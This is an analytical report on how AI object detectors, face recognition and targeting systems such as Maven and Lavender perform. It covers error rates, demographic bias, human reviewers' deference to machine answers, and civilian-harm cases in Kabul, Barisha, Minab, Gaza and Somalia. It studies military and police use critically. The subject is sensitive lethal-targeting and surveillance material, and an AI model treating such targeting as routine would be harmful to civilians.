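A detector can learn only the distinctions in its labels. A labeller can usually tell that a drone image shows a person, but to label that person a fighter, they would need to know what the person was doing and for whom. This is because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, a rule that *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) examines. If labellers guessed from clothing or posture, the model would learn to reproduce their guesses. If they also labelled the test images, a score of 95% would mean that the model's labels matched theirs 95% of the time, but would not show how often either set of labels was right.

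Developers have therefore mostly tried to infer threat from something visible, such as a weapon. This is hard from the air because, by Johnson's criteria, a rifle can be recognised only from much closer than the person holding it.

At close range, harmless objects can look like weapons. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector for security cameras trained on 14,336 images. The developers included pictures of phones, wallets, banknotes and cards without bounding boxes, so that training would penalise the model for flagging them. This can help only with the kinds of object the developers thought to include. In October 2025, an AI security system at Kenwood High School in Maryland flagged an empty crisp packet as a possible gun. After a miscommunication among administrators, armed police handcuffed and searched a student,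 Taki Allen, as Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* (2025) reports. Better communication among the staff could have prevented the harm despite the system's error.

Correctly detecting a gun does not establish the person's role, since guards, farmers and people defending themselves also carry guns. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) describes a detector that combines a weapon's appearance with the position of the body. Its developers left it to future work to distinguish threatening poses from harmless ones and aggressors from victims.

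Models that combine vision with language can describe a whole scene, which might supply some of the missing context, but their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) tested such models on clips drawn mostly from films, web videos and news. When asked to mention weapons only if visible, the models ended 91% of their descriptions with a sentence such as "no weapons are visible", sometimes directly after describing a gun. With a neutral question, 6% of descriptions contained any such denial. The definition of a threat also affected the results of a separate model that tagged speech. It marked 715 lines as threats when the definition included giving orders, and 129 lines in the same recordings when it covered only threats of violence.

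*FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for bias in these models, includes the question "Does this person look like a threat in this image?" Comparing the answers for different groups of people can reveal bias, but not how accurately a model identifies threats, because the question has no correct answer for a photograph of someone standing in a street.

Detecting signs of protection is an easier problem because the sign is in the image. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, finding the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes training models to recognise such emblems in both daylight and infrared images, and to use posture to separate combatants from others, but it reports no test of the idea. An enemy can copy an emblem, just as it can copy an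 unencrypted IFF reply, and the absence of either does not prove that a person or vehicle is hostile. A detector may also miss an emblem. Faster R-CNN was one of the three designs that detected no people in the darkest of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's images, so it could detect a red cross by day and miss it at dusk.

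## Tests of face recognition and the people who check it

Face recognition has been tested much more thoroughly than software that judges whether someone is a fighter, because testers can usually establish whether two photographs show the same person.

### Matching one face and searching many

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match. In one-to-one matching, the software compares one face with one other, for example a traveller's face with the photograph in her passport. In one-to-many search, it compares a face with every face on a list, for example when police search a million mugshots for an unknown man.

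A face recognition score is not a probability, and as with object detectors, scores from different products are not comparable. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that some developers use scores from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000.

Searching a longer list gives the software more chances to be wrong. Let f be the false match rate, the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that someone who is not on a list of N people will match somebody on it is

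1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

This is roughly f × N while the result is small. The table uses a false match rate of one in a million.

| People on the list | Chance that an unlisted person matches someone | False alerts among 10,000 unlisted passers-by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 6,300 |

An error rate that is excellent for checking passports would be useless for searching a crowd for anyone on a list of a million people. The system's owner can raise the threshold as the list grows, but will then miss more of the people on it. However, NIST notes that certain search algorithms adjust their scores to the list and can keep false alarms roughly constant as it grows, so buyers need to test the search itself rather than extrapolate from one-to-one results.

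### Good images and bad ones

NIST runs a continuing evaluation in which it tests developers' algorithms on photographs the developers have never seen. The algorithms do very well on good images. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports one-to-one results from March 2026 for more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th on photographs from border crossings failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found in one-to-many search.

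Poor images are less of an obstacle to face recognition than they were. In *Face Recognition* (2026), a June talk, Patrick Grother of NIST describes adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searching it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, when given later photographs, including one in full profile. They had trouble with a few other pictures. He was outside the top 50 when they searched with one of these, and only one algorithm found him from another, ranking him 15th. The demonstration used one man's face, so it shows what the software can do but not how often it succeeds.

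Grother concludes that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent, leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new image is unaltered and was not taken in very bad conditions. Several of these conditions fail in war. Records may be old, and young people's faces change quickly. When NIST tested a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm on a database of 1.6 million travellers, it missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose stored photographs dated from their early teens when the search came ten years later. The algorithm was most accurate for people who were 30 to 60 in the first photograph.

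Very small images cause a more dangerous error, the false match. Grother shows a comparison with a face image of 32 by 24 pixels that gave two different people a high similarity score. He also shows an algorithm whose false matches rose along with its misses as the head turned away from the camera. In that case, a threshold chosen on good photographs would wrongly match some people and miss others. The hypothetical camera from the earlier discussion of the Johnson criteria would capture a 15-centimetre-wide face at 24 pixels across only within about 46 metres, but it could recognise that something was a person at ten times that distance.

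### Differences between groups

A face recognition system usually applies one threshold to everybody, but the false match rate at that threshold varies greatly by sex, age and region of birth. In one NIST example, a one-to-one algorithm was set to produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons, but the actual rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. All the photographs were well-lit portraits.

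NIST also ran searches against a list of about 350,000 people. It set the threshold so that 0.2% of eastern European women who were not on the list would match someone on it. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, so around 40% of those not on the list were matched to someone on it. In another example, the rate for West African women was 19 times higher. With a different algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women.

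Part of the gap arises because the list held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as eastern European women, which gave an East Asian woman more chances of a false match. Dividing by the numbers listed reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold. The same correction widens the West African gap from 19-fold to about 50-fold, because the list held few West African women.

A better camera would not remove these differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that misses often come from poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin, but that false matches occur even in excellent photographs. One cause of false matches is training the algorithm on too few faces from a group. Setting the threshold for the worst-affected group protects that group but causes more misses for everyone. Choosing a different algorithm may sacrifice less accuracy, since NIST (2019) found that the search algorithms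 with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate.

Most false matches occur between people of the same sex and region. If soldiers abroad compare local men with a watchlist of other local men, nearly every comparison is of the kind most likely to produce a false match. An average error rate measured on a worldwide mix of faces would then be far too low, particularly if the developer had trained the software mainly on faces from elsewhere.

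### How well reviewers choose from a list

In police investigations, the software often has no similarity threshold and returns a fixed number of the most similar faces. If the wanted person is not in the database, every face it returns is a false match. The software's false alarm rate in these searches is therefore 100%, and only the reviewer can keep the people on the list from being misidentified.

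In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how well people check face recognition matches. They used commercial software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most like each applicant's. In half of the trials, they replaced one of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that the applicant was absent.

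| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and other members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%, better than the average student or passport officer, but would never have caught a fraud. The officers checked about 60 lists a day at work, but their years in the job did not predict their accuracy. Individual officers and examiners scored from 20% to 85%, so testing people before giving them the job could help more than experience does. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* examined how to choose them.

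The examiners missed the applicant about as often as the others did, but they picked the wrong person less often, which is the error that would harm an innocent suspect. White and colleagues could not tell whether training or natural ability explained this difference, and seven examiners are too few for a precise estimate of it.

A larger database makes the reviewer's job harder too, because the software can find closer lookalikes in it. In an earlier experiment, people chose from ten faces selected from a much smaller collection and were wrong about 30% of the time. The passport photographs were also taken years apart, while the earlier test used photographs from the same day. But ageing can't explain the reviewers' errors on lists that didn't include the applicant, which White and colleagues attribute to the lookalikes.

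They concluded that human error could halve the accuracy of the whole system. That conclusion applies to the arrangement they tested, which hid the software's scores and shuffled the faces. A reviewer who knew which face the software ranked first would probably find more of the applicants who were on the list, but would also wrongly match the top-ranked person more often when the applicant was absent.

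### What the machine's answer does to the reviewer

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some first saw a label giving an earlier decision on whether the faces matched, and their ratings shifted toward that decision. The shift was the same whether the researchers credited the decision to a computer or to a person. The problem may therefore not come entirely from trust in machines, and replacing the software with a colleague's opinion would not remove it.

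Telling people to disregard the answer doesn't prevent the effect either. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes an early experiment in which a made-up algorithm was right in 60% of cases, wrong in 20% and undecided in the rest. Participants did better when its label was right and worse when it was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. As the 2025 paper's title indicates, people rely on the software more when they are hurried. They also rely on it more when faces are harder to see. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm influenced participants more when the people in the photographs wore masks.

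A 2025 experiment simulated a police search more closely. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a culprit's face with the faces of three candidates. In one task the researchers randomly assigned similarity scores to the candidates, and in the other they randomly assigned personal details, including a record of similar crimes. Participants thought candidates with a high score or a matching record looked more like the culprit. None of the candidates was the culprit, yet 74% of participants picked one in the task with scores and 57% in the task with personal details.

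This can also lead to correlation neglect. A detective who reads a suspect's criminal record before comparing the faces may later count the record and the resemblance as two independent pieces of evidence.

Software can still improve people's decisions. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance* cites experiments in which people who had help from a real algorithm were more accurate than people who did not. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* found that the software helped people notice impostors when impostors were rare, which is when people working alone tend to miss them. But that paper also reviews earlier work and concludes that a person paired with an algorithm falls well short of what the two could achieve if each corrected the other's errors.

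Trained examiners and software did better together when each judged independently. In 2018 Phillips and colleagues tested forensic examiners, reviewers, people with exceptional natural ability, fingerprint specialists, students and four algorithms on pairs of photographs. According to Grother's summary, the first three groups were statistically indistinguishable, individuals in every group varied widely, and some people in four of the groups scored perfectly. The algorithms had improved rapidly between 2015 and 2017. Averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm gave more accurate results than averaging two examiners' ratings.

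The examiners made their ratings without seeing the algorithm's. Copying this arrangement would be slower than letting an officer glance at a ranked list, and it requires examiners who are good at the task.

### Live cameras and wrongful arrests

Police mainly use face recognition to compare passers-by on live cameras with a watchlist and to identify people in crime-scene images. Live systems need a high threshold because almost nobody walking past is on the list. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the London Metropolitan Police's system and reported in 2023 that, at a threshold of 0.6, it detected 89% of listed people. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. With 1,000 on the list, it wrongly flagged about one in 60,000, as the formula for list size predicts.

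Suppose 60,000 people walk past the camera and one in 10,000 of them is on the longer list. The system will correctly flag about five people and wrongly flag ten, so only a third of its alerts will be right. If police use the same software and threshold in a place where one passer-by in 1,000 is on the list, about 84% of alerts will be right.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran such a system with much less care. The US Federal Trade Commission found that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that staff confronted customers because of false matches and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

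The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for 11 hours. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The officers could have caught the mistake without a better algorithm or an expert in faces by comparing the suspect in the footage with the woman they were arresting.

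Like casualty counts, the nine cases are a minimum, and there is no total from which to calculate a rate. They include only people who could show both that they were innocent and that face recognition had led police to them.

The threshold may offer less protection in a search than it appears to. Grother describes a procedure for using Clearview AI in which a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and the investigator can then lower the threshold to 42, which returns two leads. The empty result was evidence that the culprit might not be in the database, so lowering the threshold produces leads from the searches in which a lead is least likely to be right. An investigator who must produce a suspect still has a reason to lower it.

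### How far the comparison with combat goes

In both face recognition and combat identification, most matches can be wrong when real targets are rare, even if the software is excellent, and a person who sees the machine's answer first tends to agree with it. Experiments on faces are better evidence that people defer to the machine than most experiments on combat aids, because the researchers often assigned the labels or scores at random. When they did, any shift in judgement must have come from the label or score, not from a clue in the photograph.

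Police and combat identification differ mainly in the time available and what happens after a mistake. A detective can look for an alibi, check a telephone record or put the match aside, while a soldier who thinks a man is about to shoot may have seconds. Even with time, the officers who arrested Woodruff missed the evidence against their identification, as the F-15 pilots over Iraq did in 1994. Looking longer at the same two faces may not help much. In White and colleagues' first experiment, students with no time limit did no better than a different group given 18 seconds per list in another experiment, though the two experiments used different photographs.

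Police can release someone they have misidentified. An officer who stops a person after a live alert can ask for identification, and a fingerprint check can correct a wrong arrest, although the person may already have lost a job or spent days in jail. A missile strike can't be corrected this way, so an attack needs a much higher match threshold than a police stop, even with the same software and watchlist.

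The right match threshold also depends on the purpose of the list. A match protects a hostage but counts against a wanted man, so a list of hostages needs a low threshold and a list of wanted men a very high one. If a force loaded both lists into one system with a single threshold, that threshold would be wrong for at least one of them.

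## Strikes on people wrongly identified, with and without AI

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American evacuation of Kabul, US drone crews followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours. Analysts believed the driver was preparing a car bomb for the Afghan branch of Islamic State. When he parked in a courtyard, US forces fired a missile at the car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers US forces had watched him load held water. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. Nobody has reported that AI helped identify him.

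The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported that November that nobody had broken the law. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and some 170 Afghans at the airport, and the military had received intelligence warning of another attack involving a white Corolla. White Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul, so the description did little to identify the right one. If the city had 5,000 of them (an invented number) and one held a bomb, the chance that any particular white Corolla held it would be 1 in 5,000, based on the description alone.

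The rest of the case against Ahmadi came from watching him. Early in the day he stopped near a building that analysts associated with Islamic State, and after that each passenger and container seemed to fit. But a man running errands for an aid organisation also drives around, picks up colleagues and loads heavy containers. Observations that are equally likely whether a man is a militant or an aid worker don't change the odds that he is a militant, however often they are repeated. The Kabul team had eight hours, while the crew of the Vincennes had convinced themselves of a false picture in under four minutes, but the team did no better because they kept collecting the same weak kind of evidence. They would have learned more by checking who used the office where Ahmadi filled the containers than by watching another hour of video.

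Said also found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. The strike team had missed the child, which he thought was easy to do in real time. An object detector might have spotted the child, as Maven's software spotted the shepherd in the recorded video, but no detector could have determined from the image whom Ahmadi worked for. Said recommended assigning someone in the strike team to question its conclusions, which would help most if that person could also look for evidence from outside the video.

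### Barisha, 2019

AI reportedly did contribute to an earlier strike, described in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. Project Maven's software detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm.

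The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book on the project, and her reporting is the only source for it.

If that reporting is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Nothing in the account suggests that it labelled the men as fighters. The commander made that judgement at night, during a raid, when he had good reason to fear that an approaching vehicle was bringing reinforcements. The three men would have survived if the software had missed the vehicle, and a more accurate detector would not have saved them.

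Better detection can therefore increase wrongful attacks even when the software makes no errors. Suppose commanders on such raids wrongly attack one in ten of the civilian vehicles they know about. If software raises the number of civilian vehicles noticed over a series of raids from ten to 20, wrongful attacks rise from one to two, although commanders are no more willing to fire than before. Commanders want the software because it would also find more of the real reinforcements.

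### The Minab school, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, three missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room after the first missile and called parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. The local prosecutor later gave a total of 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to DeCamp's (2026) *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*.

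The mistake here was to misidentify a building, and with it everyone inside. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. In *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore describe satellite images that show a single compound in 2013, a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016, and dozens of people apparently playing in the courtyard in December 2025. Two people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told them that US Central Command had worked out the strike coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The CIA had blamed that agency's databases, among others, for the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade 27 years earlier.

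The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an American intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the site several more times without updating the record, according to a letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026). One of them, Kaine (2026), wrote separately that officials kept revalidating the school as a lawful target. As before the Belgrade bombing, each check started from the same faulty record.

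Officers also missed a later chance to catch the error, in a clear case of disuse. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that told users to re-verify old intelligence. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war.

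Officers could learn to ignore such warnings if most were false alarms. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 planned targets carried a warning, and that two of the 400 sites had changed use. An officer who ignored every warning would be right 398 times. But re-checking all 400, at an hour each, would take 50 analysts one working day, and according to the senators the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows that the military did not. That is hard to dispute for a fixed building that anyone could get satellite images of.

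#### People or AI?

Within days, people suspected that AI had played a part in the strike. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether the Maven Smart System helped identify the school as a target. The system grew out of Project Maven, but it does much more than detect objects. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, then suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapon.

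In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), Albergotti reports that former military officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. In their view, the base came from a list of targets that American analysts had compiled over decades, whereas the military's AI mainly helps to find unknown or moving targets. People would have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike, but they had little reason to doubt it without comparing old and new images.

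The Decoder, however, repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside the Maven system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be true if the software mostly ranked and packaged targets from the old list. AI would then have sped up a launch based on an existing error. Just Security also raises the possibility that a tool which took in the old labels without checking them "may have laundered" the mistake by making it look like the product of analysis, though it notes that officials thought an AI origin unlikely.

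In October, DeCamp relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation lists overreliance on AI among the contributing causes, alongside flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. This second-hand account doesn't make clear what people relied on AI to do. They may have assumed that any target in the system had already passed a check, or they may have read a machine's summary instead of ordering new images. A rule about who must verify a target would address the first mistake, and a display that shows the date of the evidence would address the second. Even so, the October account is a reason to doubt the simplest version of the March story, that AI played no part in the strike. Albergotti's sources spoke before the investigator had submitted a report.

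#### The state of the inquiry

An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that a strike had hit the school site. Cohen's sources said that the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, completed within a week, pointed to American responsibility. The third stage, in which analysts review all the imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. An official told Cohen that an independent investigation was meant to replace it.

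The general leading that investigation, who came from outside Central Command, submitted a first version in April. In May a US admiral called the inquiry "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026). In July the senators demanded the complete, unredacted findings within a week. By mid-October, DeCamp reports, advisers to Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had told colleagues that the public would not see the findings before the elections of 3 November, although officials said the work had been all but complete for months. The Pentagon does not appear to have released them since. President Trump has said he does not think a conclusive report is possible.

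Nearly everything known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials. Some may have wanted to protect an agency, a commander or a supplier. The explanations "old data", "ignored warnings" and "too much trust in AI" each place the blame on different people. The satellite images are the strongest evidence, because anyone can check them.

### Recommended targets in Gaza

Whether AI contributed to the error at Minab is disputed, as is whether the Israeli army let a machine decide who counted as a fighter in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, working with the Hebrew site Local Call, published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. By their account, it scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it marked as many as 37,000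 people.

The officers said that early in the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred marked names by hand and found about 90% correct. The army then approved wide use of the list. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify fighters or to predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it is lawful.

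If the officers' figures are right, the system wrongly marked one person in ten, or 3,700 of 37,000. The same performance could look excellent in a technical test, because Gaza had very roughly 600,000 adult men before the war, and 3,700 false flags would be a false-alarm rate of under 1%. The officers also said that the army often attacked marked men at home at night, when a wrong flag would also endanger their families.

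A 20-second check that the target is male could do almost nothing to reduce this error. If nearly everyone on the list is a man, nearly everyone passes, and the odds that any one of them is a fighter barely change. At 20 seconds per name, one person working 40 hours a week could approve all 37,000 names in about five weeks.

The 90% figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One officer said the system's training data included people who worked for Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider fighters. If the checkers accepted the same definition, the figure would measure how often Lavender agreed with the army's files, not how often the marked men were lawful targets. The officers also said the number of marked people changed when commanders moved the cut-off score. Lowering the cut-off adds weaker cases, so accuracy measured at one cut-off would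 overstate accuracy at a lower one.

The army's records could settle much of the disagreement about review. Analysts who examined each name independently should have rejected about one in ten. If the records show that analysts rejected almost none, that would support the officers' account.

### Where the errors began

The table lists the correction that would have prevented the outcome in each case. The Gaza entry is based on the officers' account, which the army disputes.

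| Case | What the machine did | Where the error began | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul | No known role | People, who read ordinary errands as preparation for an attack | A check on the address; perhaps noticing the child |
| Barisha | Reportedly detected a real vehicle | The commander, who judged it hostile | Stronger evidence of a threat before firing |
| Minab | Displayed warnings that data were old; any other role is disputed | Shared data, which showed the school as part of the base | An updated record, or obeying the warnings |
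| Gaza | Marked people as fighters, about one in ten wrongly | The machine, partly through its training labels | Reviewers with time and separate evidence |

There is no good evidence that the machine made the first mistake in any of the three American cases. This does not show that such mistakes are rare, because journalists found these cases through survivors, satellite images and a book, and the Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI. If an officer accepted a detector's wrong label, the public would usually hear of it as the officer's wrong decision.

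The table also shows why the evidence a reviewer sees matters so much. In the reported accounts of Minab and Gaza, the human reviewer had no new evidence about the target before the attack. In Kabul, the reviewers had plenty of new evidence, but nearly all of it was aerial video.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Four cases cannot show whether AI has raised or lowered civilian harm overall. The only before-and-after comparison is for Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. It uses counts by Airwars, which records strikes that local sources, the military or others attribute to US forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures Shabibi published with Airwars.

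| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the greater number of strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. The rise from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31) is weak evidence that the average strike became more dangerous. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

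Strikes in Somalia had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities" and loosened those rules. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

Looser rules lower the decision threshold, and that alone could produce everything in the table. Maven could have the same effects by finding more possible targets. Because the two changes came together, we cannot tell from the total how much each contributed. Separating them would require comparing strikes made under the same rules with and without Maven, and the Pentagon does not publish which strikes used it.

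In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi reports that the software arrived at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. According to Manson, special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. If so, Maven's arrival date is a poor guide to when it began to influence strikes.

The comparison does weaken the opposite claim, that AI made strikes in Somalia safer. The data cannot rule out that deaths would have risen even further without Maven, but nobody has published evidence for this, and Shabibi found none.

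### How AI might reduce civilian harm

AI lets a force watch more places for longer, and software does not tire. In Kabul, a detector running on the drones' video might have marked the child in the two minutes before the launch. Palantir, the company that built the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but offered no figures. The public evidence for this benefit consists mostly of individual stories such as the shepherd's, together with tests showing that people miss rare things. More watching also brings more civilians to the attention of someone who may misjudge them, as the Barisha case illustrates.

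AI could also make up for a shortage of analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who oversaw Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Software that searches old images for changes would help a small staff, but the gain disappears if the force uses it to justify employing fewer people. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon dissolved its civilian-protection programme before the Iran war. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon cut key staff, scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

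The most convincing proposal is to check every planned target automatically against public records of schools, clinics and other protected places. The school in Minab had a website and a social media presence, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. A program that looked up each set of coordinates on a public map could have sent the target back to an analyst. The software can be simple, and a false alarm takes up only some of an analyst's time, while a correct alert can prevent a strike on a school. An alert that a map shows a school at the site is also harder to dismiss than an alert that the data are old.

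Such a check has the same weakness as IFF. It can give good evidence that a site is a school, but finding no listing is poor evidence that no civilians are there. It would help little where people have fled their homes and are sheltering in buildings that no map lists as shelters. An enemy could also add false listings, though reviewers could compare them with images. The alert also has to reach somebody who will act on it, and this failed twice at Minab. The analyst's note never reached the database, and the commanders who saw warnings set them aside.

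Albergotti compares the debate with the one about self-driving cars, which attract more outrage per crash than human drivers even if they crash less often. Anyone can count crashes per mile for both kinds of car, but no armed force publishes wrongful attacks per target examined, either for analysts working alone or for analysts with AI. The claim that AI spares civilians is therefore plausible but untested.

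### Whether approval amounts to control

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that having a person approve each strike may not give people enough control over decisions that AI has helped to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Defenders of military AI usually cite this approval as the safeguard. The pace of the Iran war supports the witnesses' concern. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month, an average of more than 400 a day. If one target in 1,000 had changed use since anyone last checked it, that month's list would have included 13 places like the Minab school.

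Former officials told O'Connor that the AI largely did what its makers had programmed it to do, and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. That explanation is too generous for at least the first day, because analysts could have checked fixed targets during the weeks of planning. An hour's work on each of 1,000 targets would occupy 125 people for one eight-hour day, a small effort for an air campaign of that size. By Cohen's account, commanders had also been warned. Targets that appear once the fighting has started are harder to check, because a truck or a launcher may move before anyone can take a second look.

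The case for AI and the testimony against relying on approval are compatible. Albergotti reports that the Maven system condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. If a force used some of the time saved to get new images and a second opinion, AI would probably protect civilians. It could also use all of that time on more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries are deploying these systems mainly to generate as many strikes on military targets as possible. The Iranian campaign fits his description better than it fits that of a force using the time for extra checks.

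Approving targets gives a reviewer control only if he sometimes refuses, and for good reasons. Armed forces could test whether their reviewers do this by adding known schools and clinics, mislabelled as barracks, to the target lists used in exercises, and counting how many the reviewers approve when given 20 seconds, five minutes or an hour for each.

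## What identification systems have had to prove before use

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army tried to give its armoured vehicles the kind of coded question and answer that aircraft had used since the Second World War. FAS's *Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS)* describes how the device worked. When the gunner fired the laser rangefinder, an antenna aligned with the gun sent an encrypted query at 38 gigahertz. A friendly vehicle with a working transponder answered, and the gunner saw or heard "friend". Otherwise the result was "unknown", and the gunner had to follow the ordinary rules for opening fire.

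### The 95% device

BCIS is one of the few identification systems with a published accuracy figure. *Testing In a Joint Environment* (2005), a briefing on military testing, gives it a more than 95% chance of correctly identifying a friend within one second, on a dirty battlefield and at ranges of 150 to 5,500 metres. The briefing marks its values as notional, so the figure is better read as a specification than as a test result. According to FAS, the hardware delivered in 1995 met or exceeded the army's expectations, but FAS gives no count of trials or errors.

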